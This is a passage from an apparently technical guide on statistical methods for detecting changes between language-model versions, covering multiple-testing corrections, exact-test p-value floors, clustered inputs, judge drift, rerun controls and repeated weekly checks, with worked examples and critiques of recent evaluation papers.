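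The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 inputs and a significance level of 0.05, the tester declares that an input has changed only if its p-value is 0.05/200 = 0.00025 or less. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of at least one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 200 × 0.00025 = 0.05. This holds even if the tests are related to one another.

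Some tests cannot produce a p-value that small. One example is a signed-rank test on runs paired by number, though pairing them is a mistake because runs have no natural pairs. With n pairs, only two of the 2ⁿ sign patterns have every difference pointing the same way, so the smallest attainable p-value is 2/2ⁿ. That is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.00195 for ten, so with ten pairs even an input that went from passing every time to failing every time could not reach 0.00025.

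An unpaired test can produce a much smaller p-value. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20 runs on an input, and if nothing changed, each choice is equally likely to be the new version's runs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/184,756, or 0.000011. The next table shows the smallest possible p-values for several numbers of runs, and the largest number of inputs for which they still meet Bonferroni's threshold.

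| Runs per version | Floor, paired by number | Most inputs | Floor, unpaired | Most inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | none | 0.10 | none |
| 5 | 0.0625 | none | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 6 | 0.00016 | 321 |
| 10 | 0.00195 | 25 | 0.000011 | 4,618 |
| 13 | 0.00024 | 204 | 0.0000002 | 260,015 |

For pass-or-fail runs, the unpaired test is Fisher's exact test. Suppose the old version passed all ten runs on an input and the new one passed five of ten. The tester holds the total of five failures fixed and calculates how often chance would put all five in the new version's batch. Of the 184,756 ways to choose ten of the twenty runs, 3,003 include all five failures, a probability of 0.016. Doubling it to allow for a change in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.033.

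The rank-sum test, also called the Mann-Whitney test, suits graded scores. The tester ranks all 20 scores together, adds up the ranks of the new version's ten, and compares the sum with the sums that other choices of ten would give. On pass-or-fail runs, an exact rank-sum test gives the same p-value as Fisher's test. The normal approximation can be far off at these small p-values. For a fall from nine passes to one, the exact p-value is 0.0011 and the approximation is about half that.

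A test based on random shuffles also has a smallest possible p-value. Reaching 0.00025 takes at least 3,999 shuffles per input, and getting a stable result takes many more.

With only ten runs per version, Fisher's test has so few possible p-values that it flags an unchanged input at most about 1.3% of the time, whatever the pass rate. Without correction, the 200 inputs would produce two or three false alarms on average, and fewer if many of them always pass. If they all had pass rates near 50%, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be above 90%.

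### Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Sture Holm published a less strict version of Bonferroni's correction in 1979. With 200 inputs, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199, and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the tester stops and declares a change only for the inputs before it.

Holm's procedure also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 0.05. Suppose u of the inputs are unchanged. Only changed inputs come before the first of these in the sorted list, so its threshold is at most 0.05/u. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the u unchanged inputs to have a p-value of 0.05/u or less, and the probability of that is at most u × 0.05/u = 0.05. Holm's procedure never flags fewer changes than Bonferroni's, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni's.

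The procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the declared changes. The tester again sorts the p-values, but compares the smallest with 0.05/200, the second with 2 × 0.05/200, and so on up to 0.05. The tester finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and declares that input and every input before it changed. If the two smallest p-values were both 0.0004, both inputs would be declared changed, because the second p-value is below its threshold of 0.0005, even though the first is above its threshold of 0.00025.

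The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of false alarms. If the tester lists every input with a p-value of t or less as changed, the list should include at most about 200t unchanged inputs by chance. If the list has k inputs, the share of false alarms is then at most about 200t/k. For this to be 0.05 or less, t must be at most 0.05k/200.

*Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the German-language study that compared ratings on 585 questions, is small enough to illustrate all three procedures. A language model answered each question in five settings: reasoning in German, English or French, reasoning without instructions about language ("free"), and no reasoning. Comparing every pair of settings takes ten signed-rank tests.

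| Better setting, worse setting | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, French | 0.000000008 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| None, English | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| Free, French | 0.0013 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| German, French | 0.0027 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| None, German | 0.0033 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| None, free | 0.0080 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
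| English, French | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| Free, English | 0.53 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| German, English | 0.56 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Free, German | 0.77 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni's correction would find five differences, Holm's six and Benjamini-Hochberg's seven. The researchers used Holm's, which was sensible because the ten comparisons share five sets of answers and so are not independent. The usual proof for Benjamini-Hochberg covers only independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence.

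The choice also depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If a single flagged input can block a release, the family-wise error rate is the one to control. If engineers will read through a list of 20 flagged inputs, they can tolerate about one false entry, and Benjamini-Hochberg at the 5% level gives them a longer list. The 5% limit applies to the average proportion of false entries over many lists, so any one list may contain more. If no input has changed, every flagged input is a false alarm, and the procedure flags any inputs at most 5% of the time.

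### What the corrections cost with ten runs

The next table applies these thresholds to inputs that the old version passed in all ten runs. The last column shows how many of the 200 inputs must have a p-value at least as small for the change to count as significant under Benjamini-Hochberg.

| New version passes | Paired by number | Fisher's exact test | Below 0.00025? | Inputs needed for Benjamini-Hochberg |
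|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.0625 | 0.033 | no | 131 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.031 | 0.011 | no | 44 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.016 | 0.0031 | no | 13 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.0078 | 0.0007 | no | 3 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.0039 | 0.0001 | yes | 1 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.0020 | 0.00001 | yes | 1 |

A fall to five passes looks alarming on its own but does not come close to the corrected threshold. With Bonferroni, only a fall to one pass or none is significant. Pairing by run number would make changes harder to detect under every correction. The smallest possible p-value from the paired test is 0.00195, so Benjamini-Hochberg needs at least eight inputs that switched completely, since 7 × 0.00025 is only 0.00175.

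The corrected test would nearly always miss an input that dropped from always passing to passing half the time, because such an input would pass at most one of its 10 runs in only about 1% of cases. With 20 runs per version, a fall from 20 passes to nine is enough for detection, and the test detects an input with this drop in pass rate 41% of the time. With 30 runs per version it does so 90% of the time, but the total for both versions rises from 4,000 runs to 12,000.

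Testing in two rounds takes fewer runs. The tester first runs every input ten times per version and keeps those with an uncorrected p-value of 0.05 or less. Suppose 12 inputs remain. The tester then runs each of them 20 more times per version, which adds 480 runs, and tests the new results at a threshold of 0.05/12, or 0.0042. The input that dropped to a 50% pass rate is significant in both rounds 54% of the time. The second test must exclude the first round's runs because the tester selected these inputs for their unusual results in those runs.

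Robert Tarone found in 1990 that a tester can sometimes relax the threshold without running anything again. The smallest p-value that Fisher's test can give an input depends on the total number of passes in both batches. An input with 15 passes in 20 runs cannot get a p-value below 0.033, so it can't cause a false alarm at a threshold below that, and the tester need not correct for it. Only inputs with totals from 8 to 12 can reach 0.0025. If 20 of the 200 inputs have such totals, the tester may use 0.05/20 = 0.0025 as the threshold, and a fall from ten passes to two then counts as a change. This is valid because the total does not depend on which version the passes belong to.

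### Corrections in recent papers

The smallest possible p-value also limits tests across inputs when a paper makes many comparisons. Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, compared prompts for translating Spanish newspaper editorials into Chinese. They ran nine signed-rank tests, six of them on 12 pairs of quality scores each. In two of those six, one prompt was better in all 12 pairs, so both p-values were the smallest possible, 2/4,096, or about 0.0005.

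Lai and Li report Holm's correction as adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare directly with 0.05. The tester multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight and so on, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. The two p-values at the floor both become 0.0045, and a raw value of 0.0039, fifth in the list, becomes 0.0195. But the 12 pairs came from only four articles, each translated with prompts in three languages. If the four articles were the inputs, the floor would be 0.125, so no result could have been significant even without a correction.

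Ties and zeros further raise the smallest attainable p-value. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines how the date in a language model's standing instructions affects its answers. It applies 48 exact McNemar tests, each on 96 questions, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00104, and five results are significant. The test counts only questions whose verdict flipped, so a p-value below 0.00104 requires at least 11 flips, even if all are in the same direction.

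Holm's thresholds become much easier to reach when many of the effects are real. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers to the same prompt are more alike from run to run than answers by different people. They tested 23 models in 13 languages, giving 299 combinations, with 30 prompts for each. After Holm's correction, the model's answers were significantly more alike than people's in 271 combinations and significantly less alike in three, all in Basque. The threshold rose from 0.05/299 = 0.00017 for the smallest p-value to 0.0019 for the 274th.

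Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*, applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to tests on 30 combinations of model and test set. In their method, a model translates a question into English, reasons about it and translates the answer back. They tested whether it helps to show the model the original question and its reasoning again in the last step. They found 18 significant gains and two significant losses. With the correction, about one of these 20 results could be a false alarm on average. Significance did not follow the size of the effect, since a gain of 0.58 points on a test set with 116 languages was significant and a gain of 2.28 points on one with six languages was not.

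Tests on single inputs are rarer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which problems they could solve, then checked whether the training had changed those abilities. They ran each version 32 times per problem, and Fisher's exact test with Benjamini-Hochberg correction found a change in 32 of 4,848 comparisons. In a coarser check, labels of "can solve" or "cannot solve" changed for 4.5% of problems on average, less than the 5.4% expected from repeated measurement of an unchanged ability.

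This is good evidence that few problems changed drastically. The tests would have missed smaller changes, because with 32 declared changes and a false discovery rate of 0.05, the p-value threshold is 0.00033. A problem that the old version solved every time would have to fall to 20 successes out of 32 to reach it.

Every correction also depends on which tests the tester counts together as a family. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which compares how human and machine writing varies over time, plans 30 families of 20 features and applies Benjamini-Hochberg separately to each. If there were no differences anywhere, each family could still produce a false alarm 5% of the time, so one or two of the 30 families would be expected to produce one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tests whether a practical setting makes models less careful about causal claims than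 an academic one. Its primary family is smaller, with four tests, one per model, each at 0.0125, and it labels its uncorrected comparisons between models as exploratory.

When inputs are tested individually, the natural family of tests to correct for has one test per input, or one for each combination of input and score if the tester checks several scores. Leaving out inputs after seeing that they did not change makes the correction too weak, and repeating the comparison every week adds more tests.

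### One question for the whole set

If the tester only needs to know whether the model changed, a single test across all the inputs avoids the correction for multiple testing. Suppose the update lowers the pass rate from 60% to 50% on each of the 200 inputs. No test could reliably detect that on a single input with ten runs per version. Across all 200 inputs, the average difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 10-point fall is more than six standard errors from zero.

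Separate tests work better when the change is concentrated in one input. If one input goes from always passing to always failing and the other 199 stay the same, Fisher's test gives that input a p-value of 0.000011, which remains significant after Bonferroni's correction. The result of the signed-rank test across inputs barely changes, because one top rank moves the rank sum by only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

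A tester can also combine the p-values of the separate tests into one. Ronald Fisher's method, published in 1932, adds the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If nothing has changed, the result follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per p-value. P-values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20 give 14.3 on six degrees of freedom, for a combined p-value of 0.027. With Bonferroni's correction, the smallest of the three would become 0.12.

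Fisher's method can detect changes that cancel out across inputs. In the earlier example, an update raised the pass rate of five inputs from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowered that of five others from 0.8 to 0.4, and the signed-rank test gave a p-value of 1. If the ten runs match these rates exactly, Fisher's exact test gives each input a two-sided p-value of 0.17, and combining the ten p-values with Fisher's method gives 0.018. The method loses much of its power when many inputs always pass or always fail, because each of these has a p-value of 1, which contributes nothing to the sum but still adds two degrees of freedom. Shuffling each input's runs between the two versions and recalculating the sum gives a better reference distribution than the chi-square table.

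Kübler and colleagues compared three ways to combine results across whole benchmarks (sets of test questions) rather than single inputs. Their pooled test adds up the flips from all the benchmarks and applies one exact McNemar test. Their largest-drop test calculates how many standard errors each benchmark's share of flips to failure lies above one half, takes the largest value, and uses simulation to find how often chance would produce one that large. The third is Fisher's method, applied to one-sided p-values.

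They simulated 1 to 20 benchmarks with 500 to 10,000 questions each, a flip rate of 10% and 1,000 repeats per setting. All three tests kept their false alarms at about 5% or below. The pooled test had the most power when every benchmark declined slightly, the largest-drop test when only one declined, and Fisher's method came between them in both cases. A normal approximation for 20 benchmarks of average size shows how much the choice matters:

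| What declined | Pooled test | Largest-drop test |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 benchmarks, by 0.4 points each | 99% | 45% |
| One benchmark of the 20, by 1.6 points | 20% | 81% |

Their experiments on compressed models include an example of each kind.

| Model and change | Pooled | Largest drop | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit weights only | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit working memory | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

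For the smaller model, the evidence of a decline comes mostly from a set of graduate-level science questions, on which 17 verdicts changed to failure and 4 to success. The decline doesn't show in the pooled test because the largest benchmark, which has ten times as many questions, improved slightly. I consider this weak evidence, because Kübler and colleagues tested 17 versions, and 17 unchanged versions would produce at least one p-value as low as 0.013 about a fifth of the time.

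They recommend flagging a model if any of the three tests rejects. That rule could raise a false alarm up to 15% of the time, though the rate was lower in their simulations. Another advantage of the pooled test is that its result does not depend on how the questions are divided into benchmarks. The results of the other two can change if a benchmark is split in half.

### Two thousand questions and two model updates

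Cacioli made the most detailed attempt to find which inputs an update had changed. He compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 on the same 2,000 questions, and each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher on average than Qwen 2.5. By his criterion, 79% of the questions showed no reliable change for Llama and 72% for Qwen. For both pairs, some of the remaining questions improved and others got worse. For Qwen, 15.3% of all questions improved and 12.7% got worse.

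His criterion, the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, starts with the measurement error of each version's scores:

error = SD × √(1 − reliability).

SD is the standard deviation of the pass rates across all the questions. Reliability is close to 1 if two halves of the ten runs rank the questions nearly the same. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two versions' squared errors. A change counts as reliable if it is more than 1.96 times this standard error. For Llama the errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so the threshold was 0.167. For Qwen the threshold was 0.107. Pass rates over ten runs differ in steps of 0.1, so the smallest reliable change was two passes for both pairs.

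That threshold is far too low for a question that the model passes on some runs and fails on others. If the pass rate is 50% with both versions, two batches of ten runs differ by two or more passes in 50% of comparisons. If it is 90%, they differ by that much in 24%. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.66 for a drop from six passes to four, yet the index classifies this drop as a reliable deterioration.

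The threshold is low because the formula averages the error over all 2,000 questions, including the many that a model always got right or always got wrong, which have almost no measurement error. Cacioli then applied the threshold to the 952 questions left after he excluded these, which contain nearly all of the noise. Averaging over only those 952 questions gives a threshold of about 0.24, and for a question with a 50% pass rate it should be about 0.44. He acknowledges that using one error for every question does not fit pass counts, and suggests a statistical model that allows the noise to differ. He also reports that using separate errors for easy and hard questions increased the number of reliable changes.

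The size of the changes is better evidence that many questions really did change. The pass rates of about 300 Llama questions moved by 0.4 or more. Even if all 952 questions had a pass rate of 50%, where noise is greatest, chance would produce only about 110 gaps that large. The Qwen changes are clearer still, since half of the 560 changed questions moved by at least 0.9, meaning the new version nearly always failed where the old one nearly always passed, or the reverse. Those 280 questions alone raise the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for 2,000 tests to 0.007, so the procedure would count every gap of seven passes or more as a real change.

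Cacioli's permutation check apparently shuffled the version labels by swapping whole batches of ten runs, which reverses the sign of a gap but leaves its size unchanged. A check of this kind can show that improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not that the gaps are larger than noise. Under shuffling, the 95th percentiles were 229 improvements for Llama and 299 for Qwen, and the same for deteriorations. Coin tosses would give almost exactly these numbers if 426 Llama questions and 560 Qwen questions had already changed and only the direction was random. Testing the size of the gaps requires mixing the 20 runs on each question and splitting them at random into two new batches.

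The Llama counts are also inconsistent. The shares for the full set come to 426 changed questions, about 220 better and 206 worse. But the 952-question subset has 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, or 591 changes, and a subset can't contain more changes than the full set. If 426 is right, neither direction exceeds the 229 changes that chance would allow, and the Llama results show no clear tendency to improve or worsen.

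Questions that started with low scores tended to improve, and those that started with high scores tended to get worse. Among the Llama questions with an old pass rate of 0.8 or more, 105 of 187 deteriorated and none improved. This happens partly because a score of 100% cannot rise, and partly because of the same selection bias that arises when a tester trims a test set using pilot runs. Grouping the questions by a separate batch of old runs would remove the selection bias.

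Cacioli recommends at least three runs per question, on the grounds that three rank the questions reliably. Three runs may be enough to describe a whole set of questions, but they are too few to judge a single one. With three runs per version, a two-sided Fisher's exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, even if the model went from three passes to none.

His breakdown by subject is a useful compromise between one overall test and 2,000 separate ones. Llama 3.1 gained in economics, law and psychology but got worse on more physics questions than it improved on. Qwen 3 gained in physics and lost ground in law. A tester who expects such patterns can run the signed-rank test on the 500 differences within each subject. With four subjects, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125 instead of 0.000025, and pooling a subject's questions can reveal declines too small to detect on any one question.

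## Avoiding false alarms from dependent inputs and repeated checks

The signed-rank test treats the signs of the differences as independent coin tosses. Suppose the ten inputs in the running example are two questions on each of five documents. If an update changes how the model reads one document, the differences for both of its questions will probably have the same sign, so the ten differences give less evidence than ten independent ones would.

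| Document | Inputs | Differences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | −7, −3 | −5 |
| B | 3 and 4 | +2, −10 | −4 |
| C | 5 and 6 | −6, −1 | −3.5 |
| D | 7 and 8 | +5, −11 | −3 |
| E | 9 and 10 | −4, −8 | −6 |

Inputs that share a cause in this way form a cluster. The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each cluster and test the averages. Here all five averages are negative, and the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, instead of 0.037. This is the smallest p-value that five clusters can give, so the signed-rank test can't reach significance at 0.05, however many inputs each cluster contains. With six clusters, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031.

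The tester can also keep all ten ranks and flip the signs one document at a time. Adding the signed ranks within each document gives −10, −7, −7, −5 and −12, or −41 in total. Of the 32 ways to flip whole documents, only the original signs and their complete reversal give a total as far from zero, so the p-value is again 0.0625. Averaging gives every document the same weight, while flipping ranks gives more weight to documents with many questions. The choice depends on whether the tester wants to draw a conclusion about documents or questions.

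### How much harm clusters do

If each cluster has m inputs and any two differences in a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. For 20 documents with ten questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. If the update helps on some documents and hurts on others but has no effect on average, a test that treats the 200 questions as independent will report a change about 31% of the time, or about 16% of the time if the correlation is 0.1.

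Those false alarms concern a claim about documents in general. If the update changed nothing, a shared document doesn't add false alarms, because the two versions then differ only by chance in the runs, which is independent for each input. The exception is a cause that affects many runs at once, such as one seed used for every question or a server fault that hits the new version for an hour, which can make even an unchanged model look different.

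Many standard test sets contain clusters. Miller lists reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, and a mathematics test that translates every question into many languages. He recommends a standard error that accounts for the measured correlation within clusters. This correction can change conclusions. When *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* grouped a large test's questions by its 14 subjects, the number of neighbouring leaderboard pairs too close to separate rose from four of nine to six.

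Cross-validation creates dependence less visibly. A researcher divides a data set into, say, ten parts (folds), trains a model on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each fold has been used for testing. The training sets overlap, so the ten results are not independent. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 210 studies that had tested such results. Of these, 204 had used a test that assumes independence, most often the t-test or the signed-rank test. In simulations with equally good models, those two tests raised false alarms about 19% of the time. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times on the same data increased the rate to 77%. Zeng and colleagues propose splitting the data into halves instead, which gives pairs of independent results for estimating the correlation.

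### Simulated shoppers and reworded messages

Some companies test advertising messages on language models that play shoppers. Helm and Priebe (2026) show in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* how badly the standard paired tests can fail in this setting. Each of ten models from the Mistral and Qwen families played 100 personas, defined by age, gender, occupation, income and marital status. The prompt quoted a customer who wanted to buy sneakers or boots, and asked whether the persona would be interested in the same product. Helm and Priebe prepared 50 paraphrases of the sneaker message and 25 of the boot message.

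To create a case with no real difference, they split the sneaker paraphrases into two halves and compared the halves as if they were different messages, so any significant preference was a false alarm. One model answered "yes" every time, which left nine usable models. The table gives the range of false-alarm rates across these nine and three combinations of paraphrases and runs, at a significance level of 0.05.

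| Personas | Sign test over personas | Sign-flip test over paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% to 32% | 1% to 8% |
| 50 | 31% to 72% | 2% to 8% |

The rates for individual models cover only the sign test. The signed-rank test does just as badly in a chart covering various numbers of personas, paraphrases and runs, where both tests reach false-alarm rates above 80%.

The false alarms happen because a persuasive wording persuades nearly all the personas. If one half happens to get more persuasive wordings, almost all the personas lean towards it, and adding personas only makes the estimate of that lean more precise. By a normal approximation, a false-alarm rate of 60% with 50 personas implies a correlation of about 0.27 between any two personas' differences. The 50 personas then provide about as much information as four independent ones.

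Helm and Priebe's remedy is to treat the paraphrase as the unit of analysis. For each paraphrase, they average the difference between the two messages over all personas, then run a sign-flip test on those averages. The test's highest false-alarm rate is 8%, or 16 rejections in 200 samples. A sound test would produce at least that many about 4% of the time, and the table summarises 27 such rates at each number of personas, so the 8% is no reason for concern.

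### Paraphrases or runs

Helm and Priebe advise spending a budget on more paraphrases rather than more runs. Their power measurements, for 50 personas and a real comparison of sneakers with boots, seem to support this. The last two columns of the table use the same number of requests.

| Model | 5 paraphrases, 5 runs | 5 paraphrases, 20 runs | 20 paraphrases, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 16% | 16% | 67% |
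| Mistral 14B | 49% | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen 14B | 66% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen 32B | 28% | 29% | 90% |

Five paraphrases have only 32 sign patterns, so the exact p-value cannot go below 2/32, and the exact test has zero power at the 0.05 level. The published procedure estimates the p-value from random flips, and the estimate can fall below 0.05 by chance. With 1,000 flips, this would happen about 6% of the time at most, which cannot explain a power of 66%. The figures must come from another calculation, possibly a shuffle of all ten paraphrases between the two messages, which has 252 possible splits and a smallest p-value of 0.008. That would also be the better test, because the third sneaker paraphrase has no more connection to the third boot paraphrase than run 3 of one version has to run 3 of another.

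The same limit contradicts the paper's theorem that the power approaches 100% as the number of personas grows, for any fixed number of paraphrases. The proof requires the test's critical value to settle below the measured effect. With five or fewer paraphrases, the patterns in which every sign agrees make up more than 5% of the total, so the critical value equals the measured effect and the test never rejects. In the measurements, raising the number of personas from 10 to 50 with five paraphrases and five runs increased the power only from 47% to 49% for Mistral 14B and from 62% to 66% for Qwen 14B.

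The advice is sound, because more runs cannot average out the variation between wordings. But for a test set with many questions, adding new questions is even better. Suppose the variance S = 0.04 from the earlier sample-size example consists of 0.03 from differences between questions and 0.01 from differences between wordings of the same question. The next table repeats two of the earlier ways to divide 1,000 runs per version and adds one with paraphrases.

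| Questions | Wordings per question | Runs per wording | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |

Replacing reruns of a question with paraphrases of it helps a little and takes almost no extra effort. Paraphrases matter most when there is only one question to ask, as in a survey about a single product.

### When both versions receive the same wording

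A tester who compares two versions of a model normally sends both the same text, so the effect of the wording cancels in the difference, as the difficulty of an input does. Helm and Priebe's equations describe this situation, since they add the same wording effect to both messages. If there is no real preference, each persona then has the same probability of answering "yes" to both messages, and the answers differ only by independent chance in the runs. A sign test that drops ties would keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%, which contradicts their theorem that it must fail. The false alarms in their data arose because the two halves contained different paraphrases.

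The cancellation is incomplete if an update changes how the model reacts to particular wordings. A significant result is then correct for the tested texts, because the model has changed on them, but the average over all reasonable wordings may not have changed. A tester who wants to claim that the average has changed should make the question or the wording the unit of the test.

The same problem arises when the update is itself a reworded prompt. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, point out that an ordinary test of equality can find a significant difference between responses to two wordings with the same meaning. They compare the responses with those to a collection of similar wordings. A tester can apply the same idea by writing several paraphrases of both the old and the new instructions, then checking whether responses to the two sets differ more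 than responses to two sets of paraphrases of the old instructions do.

### A judge that changed between scorings

A judge is a language model that grades the outputs of other models. If the judge changes between scoring the old version and scoring the new one, all the differences shift together, and adding inputs only makes the shift more significant. Even a small change can cause a false alarm. If the judge was 0.75 points out of 100 stricter when it graded the new answers in the running example, correcting for this raises the positive rank sum from 7 to 9 and the p-value from 0.037 to 0.064.

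Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by a similar amount on a specially constructed set of 48 proposals, but by only 0.11 on a broader set of 220, which could be chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. On the set of 48, a Wilcoxon test between the two Mistral versions gave a p-value of 0.0004 in favour of higher scores, although the proposals were identical.

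Subtracting the average shift does not repair such scores, because the new judge also ranks the outputs differently. For Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in the shift between proposals. Scores also depend on the judge's prompt. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, the same eight saved outputs averaged 0, 8 and 10 out of 10 under three versions of the prompt.

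The tester should therefore save the outputs as well as the scores. When the judge changes, the tester rescores the old outputs with the current judge, in the same session as the new ones and in random order. This requires no new runs of the old version. *OneDayAgent* (2026), which describes a system for long autonomous tasks, had to rescore a saved run when its original judge was no longer available. The run had scored 80.39% in March and scored 77.27% with the replacement, so a comparison across the two judges would have shown a false drop of about three points.

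Without rescoring, a change in a model's answers cannot be separated from a change in the judging. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a trained model's judged score fell from 96.67% to 93.95% between two evaluations, and the researchers could not tell which had changed. An untrained model's score had barely moved, but this did not establish that the judge was stable, because the score's uncertainty interval still allowed a shift of a few points.

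A new judge may also be unfit for use. Zhang and Yang propose checking it with about 200 calls on outputs of known quality. If more than half of the scores fall on one value, or the judge no longer separates good outputs from flawed ones, the tester should not use it, since rescoring with it would hide real changes. They have tried these proposed thresholds on only two later pairs of judges.

### Running a rerun control

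A rerun control can reveal many of these problems without the tester having to guess their cause. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect two batches of runs from one unchanged version, with the same inputs, number of runs, schedule and judge as the real comparison will have.
2. Label one batch "old" and the other "new", and carry out the full analysis, including the rules for missing answers, the averaging and any correction for multiple tests.
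3. Repeat this many times, with new batches or with different divisions of a large stored set of runs.
4. Count how often the analysis declares a change. The rate should be at or below the significance level.

How the tester divides stored runs determines what the control can find. Dealing each input's runs at random into two batches makes the differences independent and symmetric by construction, so the signed-rank test should pass even when runs share a cause. This control can find only programming errors. To find shared causes, the tester has to keep runs that share a cause together, for example by assigning whole days, servers or sets of paraphrases to one batch. Helm and Priebe's split of the sneaker paraphrases did this, which exposed the problem.

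Measuring a false-alarm rate takes many repetitions. In 200 independent control runs, a sound test at the 0.05 level should raise about ten false alarms, and would raise 17 or more only about 2% of the time. If the control runs raise too many, the tester can analyse clusters of inputs instead of individual inputs, or set the threshold from the control results instead of the textbook distribution.

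Kübler and colleagues ran four controls on Llama 3.1 at temperature 0, in which they repeated the evaluation unchanged, switched to different serving software, used one GPU instead of eight, and used an older type of GPU. In theory none of this affects the answers, but between 1.3% and 2.8% of the 25,282 verdicts flipped. Their tests flagged none of the four controls, and the smallest of the twelve p-values was 0.56. This is reassuring but limited evidence about the false-alarm rate, because a test with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise none in four independent controls 41% of the time.

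All four controls also scored a tiny amount higher than the baseline. Kübler and colleagues compared them all with the same baseline run, so if that run happened to score a little low, every control would tend to look better.

### Checking every week

If a team tests an unchanged hosted model every week at a level of 0.05, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the expected number is 2.6. Checking more often produces more false alarms. In simulations in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a test repeated after every new observation on a moving window of data raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one data set and 67% in another.

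Bonferroni's correction would lower the weekly threshold to 0.05/52, or about 0.00096. With the running example's ten inputs, the test could then never raise an alarm, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.00195. The team would need at least 12 inputs.

Most teams also collect one baseline batch of runs at the start of the year and compare every later batch with it, so the baseline's chance error affects all 52 tests. If the batches are equal in size, any two weekly results have a correlation of one half, and the false alarms cluster. The table shows this effect, calculated with a normal approximation.

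| Chance error in the baseline average | False alarms per week | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.3 |
| One standard error | 3.8% | 2 |
| Two standard errors | 22% | 11 |

Averaged over all possible baselines, the false alarm rate is still 5% a week, but the probability of at least one false alarm in the year falls to about 63%, and years with any false alarms tend to have several. A team that sees five alarms in two months is likely to take them as confirming one another, although all five may come from one unlucky batch of baseline runs in January. Running the old version again each week removes the problem. If the old version is no longer available, a baseline ten times larger lowers the correlation between weekly results to 0.09, but the analysis should then shuffle runs between versions, as with any unequal run counts.

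### Evidence that accumulates

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds. In that case it reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. The running number from the earlier discussion of stopping early, which the tester multiplies after each flipped verdict, is a product of e-values.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* describes the signed-rank version, in which a tester who expects a decline chooses a number λ before seeing the data, say 0.2, and starts with a stake of 1. For the difference with rank k, the tester multiplies the stake by 2/(1 + e^(−λk)) if the score fell and by 2/(1 + e^(λk)) if it rose. The two factors average 1, so the stake is not expected to grow if the model is unchanged. The factors are 1.76 and 0.24 at rank 10 and 1.10 and 0.90 at rank 1, so large changes count more. The ten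 differences of the running example bring the stake to 10.5, short of the 20 needed to declare a decline, although the one-sided p-value is 0.019. But if fresh runs of both versions gave 10.5 again the next week, the product would be 110 and the team could declare a decline.

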